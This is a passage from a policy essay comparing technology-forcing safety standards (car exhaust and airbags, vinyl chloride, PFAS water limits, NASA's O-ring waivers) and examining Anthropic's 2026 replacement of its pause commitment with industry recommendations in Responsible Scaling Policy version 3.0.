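Car safety rules from the same years turned out differently. In 1969 the Transportation Department proposed that cars protect people in a crash without the occupants doing anything, which in practice meant airbags, and it first aimed to cover front seats by 1973. In 1972 a federal appeals court accepted that the department could require technology still under development, but sent the rule back because the test dummy was too loosely specified. Successive administrations delayed, rewrote and revoked the requirement, although General Motors had shown that airbags could be made by selling about 10,000 cars with them in the mid-1970s. Congress passed a law requiring airbags in 1991, and it applied to all new cars in the late 1990s.

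Gerard and Lave compare the airbag mandate with the exhaust limits and argue that how a government carries out a technology-forcing policy strongly affects what industry develops. One difference is that Congress wrote the exhaust cuts into the statute, so a carmaker could not ask a judge to strike them down as poorly reasoned, and a new administration could not revoke them by itself. Both could happen to the airbag rule because an agency had written it.

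In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference*, Mashaw and Harfst trace the first fifty years of the auto safety agency, NHTSA. Congress created it to write rules that would push carmakers into safety improvements they had no plans to make. After serious defeats in court and fading political support, it largely stopped writing rules of that kind by the mid-1980s and turned to recalling defective vehicles. Recalls were popular with judges and Congress but have no demonstrable effect on overall road safety. When the agency returned to rulemaking around 2000, it mostly required features that manufacturers were already installing, such as electronic stability control, which helps drivers avoid skids, so carmakers had little reason to sue. Mashaw and Harfst think that deferring to industry's timetable may have led to more deaths, as the long delay over airbags suggests. They also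 caution that much of the decline in road deaths would have happened without the agency's rules.

Achievable rules do not always produce this result, and Mashaw and Harfst blame the courts, Congress and hostile administrations more than the ambition of the early standards. Their history still weakens the claim that a regulator can start with modest rules and build up to demanding ones, because NHTSA's rules stayed modest for decades after its retreat.

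The political scientist R. Shep Melnick made the opposite complaint in *Pollution Deadlines and the Coalition for Failure* (1984), arguing that impossible deadlines suit everyone except the public. Legislators get the easy credit that Dwyer later described, and can blame the agency for the failure. Environmental groups can sue over the missed deadline. When all polluters miss it, they all get an extension, including those who made no effort. So none of these groups presses hard for a schedule that might work.

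His argument fits the deadlines for clean air in cities better than it fits the exhaust limits. When states missed the deadlines, Congress extended them in 1977 and again in 1990. Strict enforcement of the original law could have stopped new factories from opening in many cities, which nobody in power wanted. Schoenbrod's *Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes* traces the act's troubles to Congress choosing goals while avoiding the decisions needed to reach them. The exhaust limits came closer to what he calls a rule, because they applied to a handful of companies and set what each car could emit, which a laboratory could check.

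Melnick and McGarity largely disagree about whether companies believe the threat of enforcement. When fifty state governments must enforce a deadline against thousands of polluters, companies can reasonably doubt it. The carmakers could doubt that the government would shut down the whole industry, but they could not dismiss the chance that it would approve a competitor's cars and reject theirs.

Muskie objected to extensions, and the subtitle of his *Reflections on a Quarter Century of Environmental Activism* (1988) lists "postponing deadlines" alongside "ignoring problems until it is too late." But the law he sponsored allowed for a suspension from the start, and its history suggests that the terms of a delay matter more than whether a government grants one.

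### When a standard has leverage

The limits on vinyl chloride and car exhaust had three things in common. Companies could meet them, or come close, with methods that engineers already understood in outline. The catalytic converter was an old invention, and chemical plants already knew how to seal pipes. The government could credibly threaten a penalty short of closing the industry. It also attached conditions to relief. Plants that missed the vinyl chloride limit had to provide respirators, and carmakers that missed the 1975 limits had to meet interim ones. Companies that asked for more time had to show what they had tried, as American railroads later did when they sought extensions for automatic train controls. If a government gives everyone extra time without conditions, companies have much less reason to meet the next deadline.

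Carmakers also needed others' cooperation to meet the standards. Leaded gasoline ruins catalytic converters, so the EPA had to make sure that unleaded fuel was on sale by mid-1974.

A rule requiring Security Level 5 for frontier AI developers would depend in the same way on chipmakers, and perhaps on government vetting of staff. Penalties on developers could still help, because developers that buy huge numbers of chips can press their suppliers. But a regulator would probably have to set requirements for chips as well, and offer the vetting itself. It would also need a penalty it was willing to use. A threat to halt all frontier training might be no more credible than a threat to shut down Detroit. A rule that let only compliant developers sell to the government would be more credible, especially once one developer had qualified.

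It is harder to say whether a standard with no penalty changes what companies do, but vinyl chloride allows an unusually direct comparison. Dow Chemical recommended a limit of 50 parts per million in 1961, after its scientists found liver damage in animals, but the rest of the industry stayed at 500. University of Michigan researchers hired by the trade association recommended 50 again in 1970, and the industry again did not adopt it. When OSHA made the same limit compulsory in April 1974, companies cut exposure within weeks. The penalty cannot explain the whole change, because deaths from vinyl chloride had also become public by then.

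Voluntary standards can work when other people impose consequences for missing them. Carmakers don't have to earn good NHTSA crash-test ratings, but they care about them because buyers do. A developer may likewise follow its own safety framework because customers, insurers or staff would leave if it didn't. A framework can also lead a company to build something sooner, as Anthropic's promise of stronger safeguards did with its defenses against jailbreaks, the prompts that get around a model's restrictions. But customers notice jailbreaks more easily than weak protection against spies, so they would probably put less pressure on a company to keep a promise about Level 5.

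### The cases people remember

Almost every defense of technology-forcing cites vinyl chloride and the catalytic converter because those cases went well. Writers who collect false alarms from industry have no reason to include the warnings that came true. In 1990, for example, California required large carmakers to ensure that 2 percent of the cars they offered for sale in 1998 emitted nothing, with the share rising to 10 percent in 2003. Batteries did not improve fast enough, and the state dropped the early targets in 1996.

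Regulators seldom check whether strict standards improve safety. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Gauging Control Technology and Regulatory Impacts in Occupational Safety and Health* (1995) found that OSHA paid too little attention to what its rules achieved and to what new technology might make possible. The office, which advised Congress, compared forecasts with results for eight standards, including the 1978 limit on cotton dust. As mills cut dust levels, the share of textile workers with a crippling lung disease fell from 20 percent to about 1 percent. The Cry Wolf Project (1995) cites the same report as evidence that the cotton dust and vinyl chloride rules were far cheaper than opponents had predicted. The eight standards were chosen from several dozen, so they cannot establish how often rules turn out cheaper than predicted.

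A broader comparison by the economists Winston Harrington, Richard Morgenstern and Peter Nelson (2000) covered 28 rules, most of them American. The forecasts had overstated the total cost of 14 and understated that of three. These were mostly the government's own estimates, which tend to be lower than industry's, so companies may have exaggerated more. But for the EPA and OSHA rules, forecasts of the cost per unit of pollution or risk removed were too low about as often as they were too high. Total costs were often lower than forecast because the rules had removed less pollution or risk than planned, partly due to firms that did not comply.

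## What a standard tells people about the danger

A standard can matter even if it doesn't change what companies do, because other people use it to judge how dangerous an activity is. A parent deciding whether to buy a water filter will probably compare the utility's test results with the legal limit rather than read the toxicology behind it. Defenders of strict standards worry that relaxing a standard because it is hard to meet will lead people to think the danger has shrunk. They also worry that a company that meets the weaker standard can present itself as safe, which makes it harder to object to the danger that remains.

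### Standards as public statements

The argument that a lower standard sends a false signal has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People treat the level of an official standard as an estimate of how much is safe.
2. Governments sometimes lower a standard for reasons unrelated to the danger, such as cost.
3. Most people learn the new level but not the reason for it.
4. They therefore think the danger is smaller than it is, and take less care.

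The best-known version of this view of law comes from the American law professor Cass Sunstein. *On the Expressive Function of Law* (Sunstein, 1996) distinguishes between controlling behavior directly and "making statements" that change social norms. For example, police rarely fine people who don't clean up after their dogs, but a law requiring them to do so helps make leaving the mess embarrassing. An unenforced safety standard might likewise shape what engineers regard as acceptable work. But Sunstein adds that legislators should not pass a law to make a statement if the law has bad consequences, however noble the statement seems. By that test, anyone who wants to keep an unmeetable standard for its message has to show that the message does more good than the lawsuits and delays do harm.

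In *The Economy of the Earth*, the philosopher Mark Sagoff defends environmental statutes on different grounds. He separates ethical questions from economic ones and rejects willingness to pay as a measure of what the environment is worth. He once asked his students about Disney's plan to build a ski resort in Mineral King, a wild valley in California. Many said they would visit the resort and hardly any expected to hike in the wilderness, yet almost all opposed the plan. Sagoff thinks environmental laws record what people believe is right as citizens, so a law can cost more than people would pay for its benefits without being mistaken. On this view, a legislature that weakens a goal to match industry's costs misstates what the public decided.

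Compromise is still possible. Sagoff writes that an intelligent society can hold two opposed ideas at once and balance them without reducing either to the other. For a safety standard, this suggests publishing the goal and the compromise together.

Critics doubt both accounts. Keat (1994), in *Citizens, Consumers and the Environment*, replies that the conflict Sagoff describes is between values that people share as a culture, not between their roles as consumers and citizens. If so, a legislature that relaxes a limit because of its cost may be expressing another public value. *Expressive Theories*, a survey of work by Sunstein and others, concludes that expressive theories of law are not persuasive. It points out that for anyone who aims to satisfy people's preferences, what a government says matters only through its effects. Nadler (2017) argues that people's response to a legal demand depends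 on their commitments to the groups they belong to, so the same limit may have different effects, reassuring one town and making another suspicious.

### The goal and the limit in drinking water

American drinking water law weakens the third premise, because the EPA publishes a health goal beside the binding limit for contaminants such as arsenic. The Code of Federal Regulations (2014) required utilities to define both numbers in their annual reports to customers, and to describe the goal as the level "below which there is no known or expected risk to health."

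A goal stricter than the evidence supports also misinforms people about the danger. The goal for most carcinogens is zero, which is not always justified. In 1998 the EPA set a goal of zero for chloroform, a by-product of chlorinating water, although its own scientists had concluded that low doses were probably harmless. A federal appeals court struck the goal down in 2000 because the law requires the agency to use the best available science.

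The limits on PFAS are the most prominent recent test of the two-number system. PFAS (per- and polyfluoroalkyl substances) are thousands of synthetic chemicals that manufacturers have used since the 1940s to make products repel water and stains. They break down very slowly, and studies link some of them to cancer, liver damage and harm to fetuses. The EPA set the first national limits on them in April 2024 and proposed changes two years later.

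| Chemicals | Goal (parts per trillion) | Limit (parts per trillion) | EPA proposal of May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PFOA and PFOS | Zero | 4.0 each | Keep both numbers; allow some utilities until 2031 instead of 2029 |
| PFHxS, PFNA and GenX | 10 each | 10 each | Remove both numbers |
| Mixtures of those three and PFBS | Hazard index of 1 | Hazard index of 1 | Remove both numbers |

Laboratories can reliably measure PFOA and PFOS only down to about 4 parts per trillion, and this largely determined the limit. A utility could not prove that it had reached zero. The hazard index adds up the chemicals in a mixture after dividing each by a level that the agency considers harmless:

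PFHxS/10 + PFNA/10 + GenX/10 + PFBS/2,000 ≤ 1

Water with 8 parts per trillion of PFHxS and 8 of PFNA scores 1.6. It breaks the rule for mixtures even though it meets the separate limit for each chemical.

Utilities and manufacturers challenged the 2024 rule in court. According to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *PFAS in Drinking Water*, the EPA under President Trump asked the court in September 2025 to strike down four of the six standards. In January 2026 the court refused to do so without full argument, which it heard on September 18. Meanwhile the agency had proposed the changes itself. *EPA Rollback Plan for PFAS Drinking Water Standards* (Jones, 2026) reports that neither proposal was final by November 21, so the 2024 requirements still stood.

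EPA's *Rescission of Regulatory Determinations and Removal of Related Provisions for Four PFAS* (2026) gives a procedural reason for the rescission and does not argue that the chemicals are less dangerous than the agency thought. The agency says the Safe Drinking Water Act requires it to take public comments and decide whether to regulate a chemical before it proposes a limit, and that in 2023 it ran these steps together. "It's not because they don't matter," the agency's head, Lee Zeldin, said in remarks quoted in HealthDay's *Rollback of PFAS Drinking Water Standards Raises Safety Fears* (2026). He added that stricter limits might follow. Critics quoted in LaMotte's *Key landmark regulations against 'forever' toxins removed by Trump administration* (2026) reply that the proposals may violate the Act's ban on revisions that reduce health protection.

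The EPA proposes to withdraw its goals for PFHxS, PFNA and GenX along with the limits, because under the Act it sets a goal only for a contaminant that it has decided to regulate. If it removed only the limits, residents could still look up the goals and see that the danger had not changed. Instead, they would lose the official estimate of a harmless level because of a dispute about the order of public comment periods. Even when the EPA cannot or will not regulate a contaminant, it can warn people by publishing a health advisory, which is not binding. Its 2022 advisory for PFOA was 0.004 parts per trillion, about a thousandth of what laboratories could reliably measure.

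The agency wants to postpone the limit for PFOA and PFOS, not relax it, but the postponement would add a third number to the safe level and the legal limit. The law allows exemptions only if they create no "unreasonable risk to health," a phrase it does not define. EPA's *Extending the Compliance Deadline for the PFOA and PFOS Maximum Contaminant Levels* (2026) proposes that two more years of exposure below 12 parts per trillion would not be an unreasonable risk, partly because that figure falls within the average range of state standards. Utilities at or above 12 would have to take interim steps, such as offering filter pitchers. Customers of a utility at 11 would learn that their water contains nearly three times the legal limit of a chemical whose safe level is zero, and that the government does not consider the risk unreasonable for now.

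Environmental groups did not take the proposals as a sign that the danger had shrunk. A campaigner quoted in IBTimes UK's *'Telling the Public to Drink Poison'* (2026) accused the administration of telling people to drink poison. LaMotte's CNN article reported that regulators had already removed the protections, when they had only proposed to. This kind of publicity counteracts any false reassurance, at least for people who follow the news, but few relaxations of a standard attract as much of it.

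### Whether customers understand the numbers

People say they want both figures. In 1998, before utilities had to send annual reports, Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environmental agency, surveyed customers of one utility in the state. Johnson (2000), in *Utility Customers' Views of the Consumer Confidence Report of Drinking Water Quality*, found that 70 percent were "very interested" in how much of each substance government standards allow, and 68 percent in the maximum that the government ultimately wants. Nearly a third did not know how safe their water was. Only 28 percent of those who received the questionnaire returned it, and people who care about water quality may have been more likely to reply.

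Actual reports made little impression. Another 1998 study, by Trax and Snyder, found that customers who remembered receiving a report did not recall what the terms for the goal and the limit meant. According to Johnson (2003), Congress had assumed that reports would alert customers to problems and perhaps lead them to press for better water. That paper, *Do Reports on Drinking Water Quality Affect Customers' Concerns?*, tested the assumption on a random sample of customers, some of whom read a version of a report that disclosed a violation while others read one that did not. Johnson's summary of this research, *Public Reaction to Annual Reports on Drinking Water Quality*, says that people reacted no differently to the two versions. Customers also soon forgot the real reports. Customers who overlook a breach of the binding limit are unlikely to notice a gap between the limit and the goal.

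Some people understand standards better. Most of the private well owners Johnson (2008) surveyed for *Public Views on Drinking Water Standards as Risk Indicators* trusted the standard and could compare a contaminant level with it. Well owners have to treat their own water, so they have a stronger reason to learn what the numbers mean. They also compared the level with a single benchmark, which is easier than weighing a limit against a goal.

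The reports still seem to have improved the water. Using national records from 1990 to 2001, Baker, Bennear and Olmstead (2023) found in *Does Information Disclosure Reduce Drinking Water Violations in the United States?* that violations of health standards fell when utilities had to disclose them to customers. An earlier study by Bennear and Olmstead estimated that larger utilities in Massachusetts, which had to mail the reports, cut violations by 30 to 44 percent. Since most customers barely read the reports, managers probably cut violations because they did not want to send out bad news. But these studies counted breaches of the binding rules, so they don't show whether utilities reduced contaminants further to approach the goals.

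California puts health goals to more practical use. Every three years its larger utilities must list the contaminants in their water that exceed the state's goals and estimate what it would cost to remove them. A few council members who vote on water rates will understand such a report better than thousands of customers would, and they can act on it.

### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Experts forget a requirement less easily than water customers do, but they can come to see it differently. The sociologist Diane Vaughan traced this process at NASA in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which examines how the agency came to launch the space shuttle Challenger with a faulty seal in January 1986.

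A rubber O-ring and a backup ring sealed each joint between the segments of the shuttle's two booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would never reach the rings. NASA also required a backup wherever one failure could destroy the vehicle. On the second flight, in 1981, gas ate about a twentieth of an inch into one of the rings. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, cut deeper notches into test rings and found that they still sealed at three times the normal pressure, so they concluded that the damage was acceptable. Later tests showed that the backup ring might not work, and in March 1983 NASA formally waived its requirement for a backup.

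Vaughan found that engineers repeatedly saw a sign of danger, officially recorded that the risk had risen, studied the evidence and officially accepted the risk. When the shuttle returned safely, they used that as evidence for accepting the next piece of damage. O-ring erosion was at first a departure from the design, but engineers came to expect it. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance.

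Some officials said the erosion left a safety factor of three, because it was only a third as deep as it would need to be for the ring to fail. The physicist Richard Feynman, who served on the commission that investigated the accident, compared this to a bridge on which a beam cracks a third of the way through under an ordinary truck. He wrote that such a bridge has no safety factor, because the beam was not supposed to crack at all.

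The night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53°F, their temperature on the coldest earlier flight. NASA managers objected that the data did not prove that cold was the problem, and that the engineers were proposing a new launch rule at the last minute. Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The next morning the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board. Vaughan concluded that managers had followed the rules, which allowed waivers, and had not knowingly broken them to keep to schedule, as many people believed. She also concluded that years of official acceptance had made the risk look normal.

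The case supports the argument that official approval can make a danger seem legitimate, even to the specialists who know the most. It is much weaker evidence against relaxing a standard openly, because NASA never lowered its requirement for a backup but waived it instead. The practice continued after Challenger. In 2003, foam from the fuel tank damaged a wing of the shuttle Columbia, and the shuttle was lost. Investigators reported that 3,233 of the shuttle's 4,222 most critical parts had waivers, which NASA granted whenever it could not redesign or replace a part. Keeping these unmeetable requirements on paper did little to stop NASA from flying. A lower but firm standard, such as no launches below 53°F, would have given Thiokol's engineers a rule to cite that night.

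Vaughan, too, wrote her explanation after a disaster. Engineers in many organizations accept departures from a design, test them and turn out to be right, but nobody writes books about those decisions. Her account explains how the judgment at NASA went wrong, but it cannot show how often accepted departures end badly.

### Compliance as a defense in court

Meeting a weak standard can improve a company's reputation, but under American negligence law it usually does not protect the company from lawsuits. Judges treat compliance with a regulation as evidence of care, but a jury may still find that a reasonable company would have done more. A company also cannot avoid liability just by showing that its competitors did no more than it did. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a court held a tugboat owner liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive the weather forecast,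 even though hardly any tug operators supplied radios at the time.

Federal law sometimes overrides this rule. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), a driver injured in a 1987 Honda without an airbag argued that the car should have had one. By the late 1980s the Transportation Department's much-delayed rule required automatic protection in only some new cars and let manufacturers choose the type. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that her suit would conflict with that gradual approach. The milder standard the government had settled for therefore protected Honda from the claim that a more careful company would have installed an airbag.

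Protection from lawsuits is easier to defend where regulators have examined the product. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state lawsuits over medical devices that the FDA had approved after reviewing their safety. In an earlier case, it had allowed suits over a pacemaker that the agency had cleared only because it resembled older models. So the legal effect of compliance depends partly on what the regulator certified.

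Residents of California's San Gabriel Valley sued over contaminated drinking water, and in 2002 the state's Supreme Court ruled that they could claim damages from a regulated water company only if its water had failed to meet official standards. The ruling did not protect industrial polluters. So if a limit is relaxed, people whose water falls between the old limit and the new one lose a legal claim against their regulated supplier as well as a warning.

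Official statements of danger help plaintiffs. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the EPA's designation of PFOA and PFOS as hazardous under the law on cleaning up toxic sites. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Rebuffs Challenge To EPA’s PFOA And PFOS Hazardous Substance Rule* (2026), the designation alone makes nobody liable, but plaintiffs will probably cite it as evidence that the chemicals caused their illnesses.

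A legislature that relaxes a standard can prevent some of this by stating that the new level is a minimum and does not limit lawsuits. That protects injured people but leaves companies less certain of what they have to do, and companies often ask for an achievable standard because they want that certainty.

### When a strict rule misleads

An ignored rule can also mislead people about danger, possibly more seriously. Most people never see inspection records, so they reasonably assume that companies obey the law and that officials check, and they often overestimate how well they are protected. In a 2002 Harris survey, 59 percent of American adults wrongly believed that a government agency had to approve dietary supplements before they went on sale. A shopper who knew of the Delaney Clause in the 1980s might have wrongly thought that it kept carcinogenic pesticides out of processed food.

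People inside an organization usually know which rules it ignores, so an unenforced standard misleads mainly outsiders. NASA's managers knew about the waivers and the damaged O-rings, but astronauts testified after the Challenger accident that nobody had told them. A crew that knew only the written requirement would have trusted the joint more than the engineers did.

An ignored strict rule may do more or less harm than an enforced weak one, depending on how bad the problem is and whether people learn the test results. Suppose a town's water contains 9 parts per trillion of PFOA. If the limit stays at 4 and officials never enforce it, the utility must still notify customers within 30 days of learning of the violation, and customers can then buy filters. If the government raises the limit to 12 and enforces it, customers hear that their water complies. This town is better off with the ignored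 strict rule.

In a second town the level is 60. An enforced limit of 12 would remove four-fifths of the PFOA from everyone's water, while an ignored limit of 4 would produce a notice every few months. The notice helps only residents who read it and can afford to act on it, so poorer households would gain most from the enforced limit. If the utility does not test, or hides the results, the strict rule is the worse choice for both towns, because residents would drink the same water and believe it was safe.

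Mistaking an achievable limit for a safe one is easier to correct than believing that companies obey an ignored rule. A legislature can publish the health goal next to the limit, and a short explanation can help. In an experiment with nearly 3,000 American adults, the physicians Lisa Schwartz and Steven Woloshin (2011) found that 39 percent believed the FDA approved only "extremely effective" drugs. Some participants read a brief note explaining that certain drugs have been shown only to improve a test result such as cholesterol, not to prevent illness. Of those who read it, 71 percent chose the better-proven cholesterol drug, compared with 59 percent of those who did not. Explanation is only a partial remedy, since 29 percent of those who read the note still did not choose that drug. To correct the belief that companies obey an ignored rule, someone has to inspect the companies and publish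 the findings.

The public cannot test a frontier developer's security the way it can test tap water. If a law required Security Level 5 and officials quietly left it unenforced, customers and other governments might believe that the model weights were safe from the strongest state hackers. If the law required Level 3, legislators might think Level 3 was enough, but that mistake would be milder, and a statement in the law could correct it. Anthropic's framework now lists the company's own commitments separately from its recommendations for the industry, much as the EPA separates its limits from its goals. Readers can see that the company has not promised the recommended safeguards, but they still need outside evidence that it keeps its commitments.

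## Anthropic's change from pause commitments to recommendations

Anthropic did not always separate its own commitments from its advice to the industry. The first version of its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, presented the requirements as promises about Anthropic's own conduct. The most demanding was to stop training more capable models if it could not protect them well enough. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026. Supporters and critics of the decision made predictions that events later that year partly tested.

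### The promise and its exception

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), a different scale from RAND's security levels. Each ASL paired a degree of dangerous ability with the safeguards such a model needed. The policy's first version committed Anthropic to pause scaling or delay deployment "whenever our scaling ability outstrips our ability to comply" with the procedures for the relevant level. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called the policy a "public commitment" not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe until safeguards brought the risk down to an acceptable level.

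The promise had an exception from the start. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, developed the idea of such policies in 2023 with Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic. METR foresaw that careful companies might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead. It suggested that a company could keep scaling if it thought its rivals' work posed an unacceptable risk and had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including lobbying hard for regulation. The company should then tell its employees, board and government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

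According to Williams and Freund, the 2023 text of Anthropic's escape clause applied only in an "extreme emergency," such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2.0, issued in October 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protection, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the danger. If it did so, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own systems, and press the US government to regulate.

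Those terms were easier on Anthropic than METR's. Anthropic did not have to exhaust the alternatives first, and a company can more comfortably admit that AI in general is risky than announce that its own work is unsafe.

In May 2025 Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards for the first time, when it released Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer make a good enough case that the model would not help novices produce chemical or biological weapons. The safeguards were ready, so Anthropic did not have to pause. But eight days earlier it had issued version 2.2 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which no longer required protection against theft by employees who already had access to the systems that process model weights. Karnofsky says staff had disagreed about whether the standard covered skilled insiders, and that stopping them would have been unrealistic in the time available. To a critic,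 it looks as though the company weakened the standard just before it had to meet it.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* took effect on February 24, 2026. It opens with recommendations for the whole industry and presents the company's own plans separately.

| Subject | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Training without adequate safeguards | Anthropic promises not to do it | Promise removed |
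| Rivals with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own | Anthropic will strengthen its own if rivals do, or if it has a clear lead |
| Lower threshold for AI research | A model could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher | Removed |
| Upper threshold for AI research | A model could dramatically accelerate AI progress | A model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one |
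| Duty when AI research crosses a threshold | At the lower one, make an "affirmative case" that risks are acceptable | Pursue the relevant goals in the company's Roadmap |
| Protection against theft by states | Required at higher thresholds | Recommended to the industry |

Anthropic's working definition of the upper research threshold was already the compression of two years of AI progress into one, so that part of the change is mostly presentation. Removing the lower threshold matters more. Under version 2.2, a model that could do a junior researcher's whole job would have required Anthropic to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. Under version 3.0, Anthropic has no such duty until AI progress doubles in speed, and even then it only recommends that the industry make a "strong argument" that catastrophe has not become much more likely.

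Anthropic kept the unmeetable parts of its standard as goals for everyone and lowered its own binding commitments to roughly what it was already doing. It did not weaken any existing safeguard, and it promised to keep its ASL-3 protections whatever its rivals did. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company's explanation that if careful companies paused alone, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace."

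In return, Anthropic promised more openness. Every three to six months it publishes a Risk Report, which assesses the danger from its models and explains why it went ahead with them. The reports also cover models it uses only internally if they pose significant extra risk. A Frontier Safety Roadmap lists dated goals for security and other safety work. These goals are aspirations, since Anthropic says they are not hard commitments. It does say that missing them would reflect poorly on it.

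### Karnofsky's case for the change

Karnofsky led the development of version 3.0 and had pushed for the change for about a year. He did not think existing models posed a high risk of catastrophe. He objected that the old policy required whatever would make the risk low, whether or not the company could do it.

The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its weights from state-backed hackers once its models crossed the upper thresholds. The company's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that its models would do so within about two years. Karnofsky saw no way to build such protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be much the same. The SL5 Task Force hopes to have developers ready by 2028 or 2029, which is broadly consistent with his view.

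But Anthropic could have met the standard by pausing, if it had been willing to give up its place at the frontier, so Karnofsky also has to show that a unilateral pause would do no good. He argues that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a rival's pause as an opportunity, not a warning. He does not name these companies, and outsiders cannot easily check his judgment about them.

His second argument concerns honesty. Anthropic's staff decided whether a model had crossed a threshold, and they knew that a finding that it had could force a unilateral pause. Karnofsky says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the dangerous abilities and that safeguards were on track. A simple calculation shows how this can happen without anyone lying. Suppose a company loses H if it wrongly clears a dangerous model, and C if it declares that the model has crossed the threshold.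 If p is the probability that the model really has crossed it, the company minimizes its expected loss by making the declaration only when

p × H > C

If H is 100 and the declaration leads to safeguards costing 10, the company declares once it thinks the probability is above 10 percent. If the declaration leads to a pause costing 80, it waits until it thinks the probability is above 80 percent. People demand more evidence for a finding when acting on it costs more.

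Karnofsky does not think Anthropic actually made unreasonable calls, so his evidence is one insider's account of the pressure, not a known error. If staff cannot judge fairly because a pause would hurt the company, his argument also supports a different remedy, which is to have someone outside the company make the judgment. Karnofsky favors outside review, but he calls it experimental and says it is hard to find reviewers with no ties to the company or its staff. Version 3.0 requires outside review only for extremely capable models whose reports Anthropic has heavily redacted.

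Karnofsky's third argument is that a target works best when it is, in Anthropic's phrase, "ambitious but achievable." He compares this to running five kilometers faster when he aims for a personal record than when he aims for a world record. His main evidence is Anthropic's defense against jailbreaks. Because the policy required models to resist attempts to extract help with chemical and biological weapons, researchers prioritized classifiers, separate programs that screen users' requests and the model's answers. Other teams then had to build these into their products, keep their cost low, deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, and persuade partner companies to use the classifiers too. He believes Anthropic would not have achieved this without something very like the policy.

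The same policy had mixed effects on security. It led Anthropic to spend more on protecting model weights, including by limiting how fast data could leave its systems, but Karnofsky worries that this took attention from less glamorous work that would have made the company safer in general. The level above ASL-3 seems to have created little urgency. Staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope they wouldn't have to meet the standard soon.

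The contrast between the two levels fits the Israeli experiment in which technicians stopped trying once they rejected a target as too hard. But Anthropic didn't know that strong jailbreak defenses were achievable until it built them, so it might have aimed lower in 2023 if it had set only goals it knew it could reach. The jailbreak target also carried the threat of a pause, but Karnofsky thinks it motivated people mostly because everyone in the company knew the leadership had publicly backed it. He concedes that fear of embarrassment or a poor performance review is a weaker incentive than the possibility of having to stop training, and says the effect of the new goals remains an open question.

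Karnofsky's last argument rests on what he calls the "grey zone", in which a company can show neither that a model is safe nor that it is dangerous. Anthropic entered this zone in May 2025, when it could no longer make a strong enough case that the risk of its models helping novices build weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomized trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. METR's 2023 proposal had assumed that a company using the escape clause could point to an immediate danger and rally the government. Karnofsky now thinks this was a mistake, because a company may have to spend years in the grey zone without evidence that would convince anyone else.

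If so, a pause when the company first becomes worried would be badly timed. Karnofsky expected that in the political climate of early 2026 such a pause would make Anthropic look deluded and help its rivals raise money and hire. He also thinks a company leading the race is more credible in proposing a draw than one that has fallen behind. He accepts that a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, and says he has listed some in a private document. But he does not trust anyone to define them precisely in advance.

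### Broken promises

Many people who objected to the change did not want Anthropic to follow the old policy strictly. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, called the policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. But he said the company should never have published it, and that people who break promises should be held accountable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz took a similar view in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He thanked Anthropic for admitting in advance that it wouldn't keep its word, but argued that others had relied on that word when deciding whether to support the company.

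People dispute how firm the promise was, since the policy always allowed Anthropic to revise it. Habryka says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy was a binding commitment. Some told him they were aiming to withstand state-backed hackers and were ready to pause if they could not. In a written exchange that Habryka quotes, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic who had said the conditions for a pause were unclear. Hubinger replies that he was saying only that the policy drew clear lines, not that the lines would never move.

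Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, supports the new version but concedes much of the complaint. He says early versions were enormously ambiguous about what a commitment meant, that he and colleagues presented the policy as more ironclad than it was, and that this was poor judgment. The researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that Anthropic had used the promise to dismiss critics, recruit people worried about safety and make the case for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas agreed that the policy played some role in recruitment. He disputed the point about regulation, saying the company had hoped to show that such rules worked so that lawmakers would adopt them.

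The loss of trust may weaken the new policy too. Aspirations influence a company through the embarrassment of falling short, which depends on people still taking its statements seriously. Mowshowitz points out that public anger was the only penalty for breaking the old commitments, and that Karnofsky considers the expectation of that anger one of the old policy's faults. In a follow-up post, Mowshowitz describes version 3.0 as a plan of action, which readers can trust only as far as they trust Anthropic's leaders. He also cites the policy analyst Peter Wildeford, who would consider it a failure of voluntary self-government if Anthropic were ahead of its rivals and did not meet the standards it recommends for everyone.

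Critics also doubt that a report can replace a pause as a warning. Williams and Freund argue that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have pushed governments to solve the competitive problem. A Risk Report in which Anthropic calls the danger unacceptable and still justifies going ahead would not have the same effect. Chris Painter of METR welcomed the reports but worried that without fixed tripwires the danger could rise slowly, with no single moment that causes alarm.

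Williams and Freund nevertheless came to prefer the change to the alternatives. They describe three options:

1. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused when its safeguards fell short. It would have fallen behind and, in its own view, lost its ability to do safety research.
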